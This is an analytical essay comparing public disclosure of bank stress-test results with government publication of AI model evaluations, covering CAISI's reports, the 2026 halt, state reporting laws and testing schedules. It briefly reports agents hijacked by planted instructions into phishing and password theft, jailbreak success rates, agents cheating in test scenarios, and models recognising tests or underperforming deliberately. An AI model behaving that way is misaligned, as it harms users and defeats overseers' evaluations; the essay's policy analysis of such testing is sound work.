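A published test result can help or harm a firm even if the authority orders nothing, because other people act on it. In May 2009 American supervisors published the SCAP results for 19 banks by name. Ten were short of capital by a total of $75 billion, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America. Supervisors had never been so open about individual banks. According to Feldberg and Metrick, supervisors normally keep examination results strictly confidential, and regulations forbid the banks to share them too.

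The US government has moved in the opposite direction with AI models, publishing some of its test results in 2025 and early 2026 and then stopping.

### What the 2009 results achieved

Before the SCAP results were published, many investors doubted that the test would be severe or open enough to be credible. Barr recalls that bank shares swung as people speculated about the outcome, then recovered after publication. The cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. Nine of the ten banks raised private capital by the six-month deadline, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, took more capital from the Treasury.

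Publishing the results was only one of the reasons investors regained confidence. The Treasury had money ready, other agencies were guaranteeing banks' borrowing, and the recession ended that summer. But Feldberg and Metrick point out that the government had already invested tens of billions of dollars in banks that had passed an ordinary check of their current condition, and investors had stayed nervous. Public money had not been enough to reassure them without a believable estimate of how much each bank might need.

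Judge argues that the figure might not have been believable without the $700 billion that Congress had approved, either. Suppose supervisors find that the invented bank is $10 billion short. If the Treasury will supply whatever the bank can't raise, lenders who see the published figure know that somebody will fill the gap. Without that backing, the same figure gives lenders a reason to get their money out, so the supervisor has a strong reason to find a gap of $1 billion instead. European supervisors were closer to having no backing in 2010 and 2011, and the shortfalls they published were far too small.

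### What investors learned

*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined share prices around the SCAP. Investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. When a bank's shortfall was larger than they had expected, its shares did worse.

The evidence on later tests is less clear. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found that tested banks' shares moved more than usual and traded more often when results came out, especially at riskier banks. But Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant relation between banks' projected losses in 2014 and their share prices the next day. Both findings can be right, because Flannery and colleagues counted any unusual movement, up or down, and the Federal Reserve also announced decisions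 about dividends in those years. Investors may have cared more about the dividends than about the losses.

Goldstein and Sapra (2014) make the best-known theoretical case for caution in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* They favour disclosure overall but list several costs, including runs. A depositor who reads that a bank ended the test at 5% may think the bank is sound and still withdraw, because others have read the same number and the first to withdraw get paid in full. Private doubts don't have this effect, since nobody knows who else shares them.

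Another drawback is that investors may do less research of their own. An analyst who studies a bank's loans for a month hopes to profit from knowing more than others. Official results make that knowledge less valuable, so fewer analysts may do the work, and the supervisor then learns less from the bank's share price. Flannery and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, which is somewhat reassuring, although it is hard to measure research that analysts didn't do.

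AI developers have no depositors, so a bad result can't cause an overnight run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank. The worry about independent research is also weaker, because outside researchers often lack the access to study a frontier model properly, and a detailed government report would give them something to check.

### Who would act on an AI result

A bank's investors have their own money at stake and can move it within a day. No group that reads an AI model's test results is in quite the same position.

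Business customers have reason to act on published results when the risk is to themselves. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. These findings give a company choosing a model to handle its email a clear reason to buy a different one.

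A company buying an AI model has much less reason to care whether the model can help a stranger make a pathogen than whether it can be hijacked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars, whose data officials share with the public. Crash ratings influence buyers partly because they will ride in the car. Publishing hijacking rates could influence buyers in a similar way, but publishing biological risks probably would not, because most of the possible victims aren't customers.

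A bad result can lead depositors to withdraw their money from a bank, but it may attract customers to an AI developer. Security companies and criminals both want the model that is best at finding flaws in software, so a developer might gain sales if a government announced that its model completed twice as many hacking tasks as any other.

Insurers pay for harm to other people. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks would want a government's scores for how well models can hack, because an attacker might use any of them. But if a model scored high, the insurer could only raise the hospitals' premiums. It could put pressure on the model's developer only if it insured the developer too and courts held the developer liable for attacks.

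Rival developers can check their own models for a published flaw. But if they learn from published capability results that a competitor is ahead, they may cut their own testing short to catch up. This is a reason to publish flaws and safeguards in more detail than raw capability.

That leaves legislators and the press, who can act on dangers to third parties but usually do so slowly. They also depend on publication more than anyone else, because without an evaluation a legislator may have only the developer's own claims, whereas a bank investor without a stress test still has audited accounts and a share price. The market reaction that made the SCAP results powerful would therefore be weak for the worst AI dangers, and a government that publishes evaluations of those dangers should expect pressure to come mainly through politics.

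### What CAISI published

The September 2025 report covered 19 benchmarks and compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones. When evaluators used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". The president had directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, so the report had a political purpose as well as a technical one.

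NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, is the better model for a public record. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Part of the difference came from the choice of tests:

| Test | Who has access to the tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
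|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Possibly a few outsiders | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | CAISI | 78% | 44% | 34 |

DeepSeek may have trained on the public tests, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The gap was even wider, 39 points, on a hacking test that CAISI had built from challenges on a university platform. Two models that both score above 90% also have little room for a gap between them. Readers can weigh these explanations only because CAISI published the scores for each test.

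CAISI also combined 16 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 35 models. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so V4 Pro has about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. The score measures general ability and gives little information about danger.

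The report is most useful for the details that let others judge the work. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It gave the computing budget for each agent task, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also disclosed that it ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest. The main omission is danger, since the report includes no tests of V4 Pro's safeguards or of how much it could help with weapons.

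Both reports are about Chinese models but include American models for comparison. The most worrying hacking score in the V4 Pro report, 71%, is for one of those American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the same body had already published joint reports with its British counterpart on models from two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. A testing body that publishes full reports mainly on foreign competitors will look like part of a trade policy, even if every number is correct.

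### The halt

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and share its findings inside the government.

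The Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirmed on 8 November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. The account of who ordered the halt and why still rests on the Journal's sources. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The centre has stopped publishing what its own tests find, but it still helps outsiders learn how to test models. In October Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark that it had built with the centre. A month later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on draft guidance from CAISSI. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.)

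Some objections came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. Budd accepted that the NSA should deal with threats to national security, but asked them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe products. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

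The administration has kept the rules of its testing private, much as it has the results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not said what measures its voluntary framework would use or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

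Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced little so far. The government handed over 132 heavily redacted pages, then declined to produce the key documents. Marcus found almost nothing in the pages except the names of two officials who had taken part. The non-profit's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

### Decisions that nobody can check

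The secrecy mattered most when the government acted against particular models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in the summer of 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, taking them offline for a time, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before the controls. But the test results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between officials, advisers and business leaders with access to the president.

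This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. A published evaluation would have let readers check the account. If CAISI had reported beforehand that the model could break into well-defended networks, the controls would look like a response to evidence, but if it had found nothing unusual, the administration would have needed another explanation for them.

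Every year, the public can check bank supervisors' decisions against the published test results. When the Federal Reserve blocked Citigroup's payouts in 2014, anyone, including shareholders who disagreed with the decision, could see that the bank had enough capital in the test and that the Fed had objected to its planning.

### Other public evidence on AI models

The British institute has been more visible than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's smaller budget is probably part of the reason. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gives a figure of $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three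 times as many staff.

However, two system cards are weak evidence of who finds more. CAISI can do some of its work in classified settings, and its findings led OpenAI to fix flaws in 2025. Developers also decide which outside findings to publish. The British institute publishes its own research and reports, but much of what it learns about a particular model reaches the public only through the developer's system card.

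System cards are still the most detailed public evidence about most frontier models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 described flaws in the company's own tests. No government has published anything comparable about an American model since the halt. But a system card is equivalent to a stress test that a bank runs on itself without a supervisor checking it.

State laws now require a minimum of this reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By the time such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version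 for five years. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

SB 53 doesn't tell developers which tests to run, so a developer could comply by summarising weak ones. It also requires no public report on models used only inside the company, though large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from those models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The RAISE Act also creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks, so it has long experience of deciding what to publish about private firms.

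Private testers can also compare models without waiting for a law. If one tester gave every developer's model the same test and published the scores by name, the result would be much closer to a table of stress-test results than a collection of system cards is.

Small differences in such a table would mean little, though. Suppose the tester counts how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A model may also score low only because it recognised the test.

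### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Some findings should stay out of a public report. If red-teamers get a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent, the evaluator can disclose that they succeeded but leave out the instructions and the method. The evaluator should also keep unused test questions secret for as long as it needs them.

An evaluator has good reason to delay publishing a flaw that the developer hasn't yet repaired, but not to withhold it permanently. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and publishing them after that would have put few people at risk. The developer of a downloadable model like DeepSeek V4 Pro can never repair every copy, so waiting for a full repair would mean never publishing. The evaluator therefore needs to set a publication date in advance, after which users are better off knowing about the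 flaw.

Officials reportedly halted publication in June because they feared misuse, but that fear justified a narrower restriction. A criminal who read the V4 Pro report would learn which models were best at a set of hacking challenges, and could learn much the same from the developers' own announcements. Detailed findings about Mythos might have been more useful to criminals, but officials could have withheld only those. Implementing the executive order might also have justified a pause of a few weeks, but the framework was finished in August and the centre still wasn't publishing in November.

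A more difficult objection is that developers may refuse to take part if a bad result will become public. Feldberg and Metrick make a similar argument for keeping ordinary bank examinations secret, which is that secrecy keeps bankers talking openly to supervisors. They also urge caution about disclosing much more about individual banks' stress-test results than the Federal Reserve already does. A government that relies on developers' consent to test AI models has to take this objection seriously. But it could keep the conversations and the developer's internal documents private and publish only the findings, after giving the developer a week to point out factual errors.

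Governments will also have worse reasons for withholding a result. A finding may embarrass a developer, lower its share price, or suggest that a foreign rival has better safeguards. Outsiders most need the result in these cases, because the developer is least likely to publish it. Officials won't usually give such reasons openly, so a rule should require them to choose a reason from a short list and let someone outside the agency check it.

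### A minimum record for each model

A public record could fit on two pages. The entries below are for an invented model and use the 40% limit on hacking tasks from earlier examples.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions tested | The version on sale since 1 March, and a copy without safeguards |
| Tester and access | A government institute, for six weeks, with the model's written reasoning and computing power from the developer |
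| Dangers tested | Hacking; help with biological weapons |
| Dangers not tested | Loss of control |
| Effort | 400 hacking tasks, with 20 attempts at each |
| Result | Completed 31% of hacking tasks, with a range of 26% to 36%; limit 40% |
| Check on the developer | On a sample of the developer's own tasks, the developer reported 24% and the institute got 33% |
| Recognising the test | 28% of tasks completed with obvious clues that it was a test, 31% without them |
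| Action | Two flaws fixed and one open; the developer now checks the identity of customers who want help with security |
| Withheld | Details of the open flaw until 1 June; the biology tasks permanently, after review by two outside experts |

The most valuable lines for readers may be the ones that developers tend to leave out. The 31% looks reassuring by itself. The check on the developer shows that the institute got better performance from the same model on the same tasks, which would give readers reason to distrust the developer's other scores until it explained the difference. The list of untested dangers keeps readers from treating a pass in hacking as a pass in everything. Publishing this information would not help an attacker much.

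The institute should publish a record for every model it tests, on a date it can't choose. If it could choose what to publish and when, it would be tempted to publish good news about domestic developers and bad news about foreign ones. When it has to withhold a whole result, it should still publish the record, with the reason for withholding the result and the date of the next review. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a model that did badly from one that nobody tested. For the same reason, the institute should list the frontier developers that declined to take part.

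Unreleased models need a different arrangement, because even their existence may be a trade secret. The institute could send the full record to the officials and legislators who oversee it, and publish only how many unreleased models it had tested and how many of them had crossed a limit. Because there are only a few frontier developers, people would probably guess whose models these were, but the public would at least know that such models existed.

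A duty to publish must be in law to outlast a change in government attitudes. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of its results, so an official who wanted to hide bad results would have to break the law or change it. CAISI had no comparable protection, and according to the Journal's sources, an instruction was enough to silence it. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's existing work into law and let its yearly funding rise to $20 million. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would make the results harder to hide only if Congress included publishing them among the centre's duties.

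## Deciding when to test and how to keep the test current

A model's published test results are useful only while people still use that model. Large banks change slowly enough that the Federal Reserve can test them once a year and apply the results months later. An AI evaluator on the same timetable would mostly produce results for models that developers had already replaced.

### The bank test's calendar

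Each American stress test starts from a balance-sheet date, the day the Federal Reserve records what every bank owns and owes. The final rules of September 2026 changed the calendar, and 鲍 reports that they differ little from the earlier proposals. The right-hand column below shows the 2028 test under the proposed dates, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out.

| Step | 2025 test | 2028 test, on the proposed dates |
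|---|---|---|
| Balance-sheet date | 31 December 2024 | 30 September 2027 |
| Draft scenario | None | By 15 October 2027, with at least 30 days for comment |
| Final scenario | February 2025 | By 15 February 2028 |
| Full description of the models | None | By 15 May 2028 |
| Results | June 2025 | About June 2028 |
| New capital requirement starts | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2029 |

The Federal Reserve moved the balance-sheet date so that it could seek public comment on the scenario. If it had kept the date at 31 December, banks would have had eleven weeks after seeing the draft scenario to rearrange their assets to suit it.

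The drawback is that requirements will rest on older data. The balance sheet will be 15 months old when a new requirement takes effect, up from nine, and 27 months old when that requirement ends a year later, up from 21. Once averaging begins in 2028, half of the requirement will also come from the previous year's test.

### Why once a year is enough for most banks

A mortgage or a business loan usually stays with a bank for years, so the bank will still hold most of its current loans in twelve months. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that loan balances grew by around 10% in 2025. If the invented bank's loans grew by 10% with the same mix of borrowers, its projected loan losses would rise from $30 billion to $33 billion. A year-old test would miss that $3 billion increase, but the error in the models' projections could easily be larger.

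Stress test results can change faster than banks' loans do. The Levy Economics Institute notes that the projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. It attributes this to higher projected revenue, helped by rising long-term interest rates, rather than to lower losses. It also argues that the test counts the income from high rates but misses much of the resulting fall in bond values, which ruined Silicon Valley Bank. Testing more often would not have corrected that omission.

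Trading positions are an exception, because a bank can change them in hours. The Federal Reserve proposed to choose the date for its market shock from any point in a full year, so that a bank can't prepare for a particular day.

### The buffers that stood still

The Federal Reserve would normally have used the 2026 test to update each bank's stress capital buffer that autumn. On 4 February 2026, its board voted instead to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Michelle Bowman said in the announcement that waiting would give the board a chance to "correct any deficiencies" in the models (Federal Reserve, 2026).

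The Federal Reserve published the draft scenario for comment on 24 October 2025, before the test's balance-sheet date of 31 December. A bank could have rearranged its assets in between to suit the draft, but the freeze prevented it from lowering its buffer that way.

Barr dissented because he objected to freezing the banks' buffers at "outdated levels" and wanted them to reflect the latest risks. He had already warned in a September 2025 speech that public comment would slow every change to the models. Even under the old procedure, the Federal Reserve phased in important model changes over two years.

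The Federal Reserve still tested 32 banks in June, using largely unchanged models because the new ones were out for public comment. The procedure therefore delayed new requirements and model changes, but not the test. If the next buffers come from the 2027 test, the current buffers will be based on balance sheets about two and a half years old when those results appear.

The freeze probably did not leave the banking system with less capital. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the 2026 test produced the smallest overall fall in capital since the 2020 reform. *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* compares the 22 banks that took both the 2025 and 2026 tests. Sixteen of them would have had a larger fall if the Federal Reserve had averaged the two years, so they did better in 2026 than in 2025. New buffers for those sixteen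 would mostly have been lower, or unchanged where the 2.5% floor applied. Some of the other six may now hold less capital than their 2026 results would have required. But the board couldn't have known in February whether results would improve, so Barr's objection to the procedure is still valid even though the outcome was fairly harmless.

A correction in the other direction could take 30 months to count in full. Suppose the Federal Reserve discovers in July 2028 that it badly underestimates losses on one type of loan. Under the proposal, it must take comments on any model change that would move a single bank's capital ratio after stress by at least 0.2 percentage points ($1 billion for the invented bank) or the average by at least 0.1 points. It could make smaller corrections without waiting for comments. A larger one could enter the 2029 test, count for half of the buffer that starts in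 January 2030, and count in full from January 2031.

Even the ordinary timetable requires early decisions. The Fed settled the models for the 2027 test in its September 2026 rules, about nine months before the results are due, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*.

### How many AI models fit into one bank cycle

The table lists the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 from spring onwards. The dates come from the developers' announcements and system cards where possible. CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 by 1 May, Transformer dates GPT-5.6 to the summer, and GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score appeared in September.

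| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 May | | GPT-5.5 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | |
| Summer | | GPT-5.6 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The table lists eight releases, counting each of the two November pairs as one. On the old bank calendar, the 2026 cycle would have run from 31 December 2025 to 1 October 2026, and six of the eight fall inside it. All eight fall inside the 15-month cycle on the proposed dates, from 30 September 2025 to 1 January 2027. On 1 January 2027, a government using the proposed dates would impose requirements based on models older than any in the table.

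A count of releases somewhat exaggerates the pace of change, because some new versions are small improvements. But even a small improvement may change what the model can do for a particular kind of user, and an evaluator can't tell which improvements are small without testing them.

### How fast a test wears out

A test can become useless even if nobody leaks its questions. FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

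Evaluators learn most from a test when models score between roughly 20% and 80%. The best score on Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, so the odds of solving a problem grew by about 60% a month on average. At a constant rate, the best model would have gone from 20% to 80% in only about six months. This estimate is rough because progress comes in jumps and Epoch revised the problems. Still, the whole rise took less time than the new bank calendar allows between the date of a balance sheet and the capital requirement based on it.

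FrontierMath doesn't measure danger, so no safeguard depended on it. If the same thing happened to a hacking test with a limit of 40%, every new model would soon exceed the limit. The evaluator would know that they were all dangerous but couldn't tell how much more dangerous the latest model was than the one before it.

Past progress is also a poor guide to how long the next test will last. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first and largest stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would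 suggest a slowdown.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into skill at hacking or biology, and the record covers only one developer, so this evidence doesn't justify testing seven times as often. But suppose an official chose yearly tests because models took a year to improve by some important amount. If progress became just three times as fast, models would improve that much in four months, and the test would be out of date for the other eight.

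Mehta would tie a regulator's review period for its metrics to the doubling time of AI capabilities, which Mehta puts at weeks to a few quarters. Mehta also proposes a "Capability Surge Index" to track how fast the leading developers' compute-at-risk is rising, along with threshold crossings and scores on agent tasks. Bank supervisors use a similar guide, the gap between a country's credit as a share of its economy and the usual level of that share. They must consider this gap when they set one of their buffers, but they don't have to follow it mechanically. An AI regulator could use an index like Mehta's to decide when to test more often, provided that the benchmarks behind it were still useful.

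### What could trigger a test

A government could require a test when a specified event occurs rather than on a set date. Training compute is the easiest trigger to plan for, because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is already presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But as methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If better methods explain part of the acceleration METR found, a model just under the threshold this year may be more capable than one well over it last year.

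Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger. The Federation of American Scientists explains that, under Executive Order 14409, a classified cyber benchmark determines which models participating developers are asked to share. But somebody has to test a model first to find out whether it needs a full evaluation. A short automated screen could solve most of this problem, with full evaluations only for models that score high. The screen would have to make deliberate underperformance difficult, and its threshold would stop being useful once nearly every new model crossed it.

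Release is the simplest trigger for testing because everybody can see it. But it comes late, and some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are never released. Mehta points out that internal deployments often precede public ones and involve the most capable versions, so a test before internal use would catch more. However, developers use unfinished models throughout training, so the law would need a clear starting point. A reasonable one is the first time a model can change the company's own code or reach systems outside a sealed test environment.

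A model can also become more dangerous without new training. Connecting Mehta's imaginary Model X to more systems would increase its reach, which alone could move it into the strictest tier. Mehta would therefore recalculate compute-at-risk whenever a model's reach changes. The proposal also assigns very capable models a minimum reach, so that even an isolated one never counts as harmless.

Mehta proposes combining gradual and sudden triggers. Metrics from the recent past would set the ordinary controls, and a single dangerous result could tighten them at once. This seems right for AI, because a false alarm leads to a few weeks of restrictions, while a missed jump could do far more harm. But developers would try to stay just below any single trigger, for example by dividing a large upgrade into several small ones. The evaluator should therefore compare each model with the last one that had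 a full test, rather than with the version immediately before it.

### Thirty days, 14 days and 18 months

Once something triggers a test, the evaluator needs enough time to run it. The 30 days in the executive order are enough for automated tasks and two weeks of red-teaming, but not for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

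Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The wait is short, but it applies inside the company, before the model can help build its successor. It is a useful safeguard if testers have full access from the first day and can extend the wait when they find something serious. Otherwise, it only postpones the research by two weeks.

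Laws take much longer. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues. At the pace in the release table, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would release about 20 models in that time. An agency needs time to hire people and write rules, so the delay isn't unreasonable. But if Congress had named FrontierMath Tier 4 in such a law when Epoch launched the test, models would have saturated it four months before the law took effect. Legislators should put the duty to test and the right of access into the law, and let the agency choose and replace the tests.

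### The case for fixed dates

Testing only when something changes makes results harder to compare. The Federal Reserve can compare 32 banks because they all face the same scenario from the same starting date. If an evaluator tests one developer's model in June and another's in November, after adding new tasks and better tools, those changes will account for part of the difference between the models' scores.

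Firms also need to plan, because a stress test takes a lot of work. The Federal Reserve estimated that dropping one requirement for supporting documents would save each bank more than 10,000 pages on average. In 2025 banks learned their final buffers on 29 August and had to meet them from 1 October (Federal Reserve, 2025). In April of that year, the board had proposed moving the start date to January to give banks longer. An AI developer similarly needs to reserve computing power and engineers for the testers.

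Staffing is the evaluator's tightest limit. Three of the eight models in the table date from September. If all three arrived together and a full test took one team four weeks, that team would start the third model eight weeks after it arrived. Two more teams would remove the wait but might have little to do in October. Regular work between releases, such as writing new tasks and repeating old tests, would make it easier to keep enough staff for the busy months.

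### A workable schedule

A government could use triggers to decide how deeply to test each model, and could compare developers and review its testing methods on fixed dates. The periods below are a starting point, and a trial would show which are too short.

| When | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new model, or an old one with major new tools, can reach important internal systems | An automated screen for each main danger | 3 days |
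| When the screen reaches a warning level, or the model clearly beats the last one fully tested | Red-teaming and agent tasks, with safeguards on and off | 30 days, finished before release |
| At the start of every quarter | The same core tasks for each developer's strongest model in use, including internal ones | 2 weeks |
| Twice a year | A laboratory or other human-uplift trial with the strongest model available | 2 to 3 months |
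| Once a year | Public comment on methods and thresholds | 3 months |

The human-uplift trials would always lag behind the newest model. Until the next trial, the evaluator could use the last one to judge how much a higher score on a cheaper test is likely to matter, and say plainly that the newest model hasn't been through a trial.

Every pass should expire after six months, or sooner if the model gains major new tools. A developer would then have a reason to help with the next test, whereas one with a permanent pass gains by delaying it. The evaluator would also have to meet deadlines, and if it missed them, the pass could continue for another month.

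Testing should continue while its methods are being changed. While a new method is out for comment, the evaluator can run it alongside the old one, which stays in force. For an urgent change, the law could let the agency act immediately but have the change expire after six months unless it has gone through public comment. The Federal Reserve could have done something similar in 2026 by setting provisional buffers with its existing models and correcting them later. Banks would have had to plan around a requirement that might change, but it would have reflected their latest balance sheets.

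### Signs that the schedule has fallen behind

The simplest measure is the age of the evidence. For every frontier model in use, the agency can count the days since anyone last tested that version with its current tools. An average of 40 days would be good under this schedule, and an average of 200 would mean many passes had expired. The agency should also count how often a result arrives after the developer has replaced the model.

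Rising scores give an earlier warning, if evaluators leave enough time to react. At Tier 4's average pace, the best model's score would rise from 40% to 80% in a little under four months. An evaluator who needs four months to write new tasks would therefore have to start when the best score reaches about 40%, while the old test still looks hard enough.

Some delays are easier to see from outside the agency. If the agency keeps last year's limits because this year's method is still out for comment, or developers start releasing models before the screen is finished, the agency needs more staff or a simpler test. But if serious incidents keep happening in areas that no test covers, the evaluator should spend its time on a new test, because running the existing ones more often won't help.
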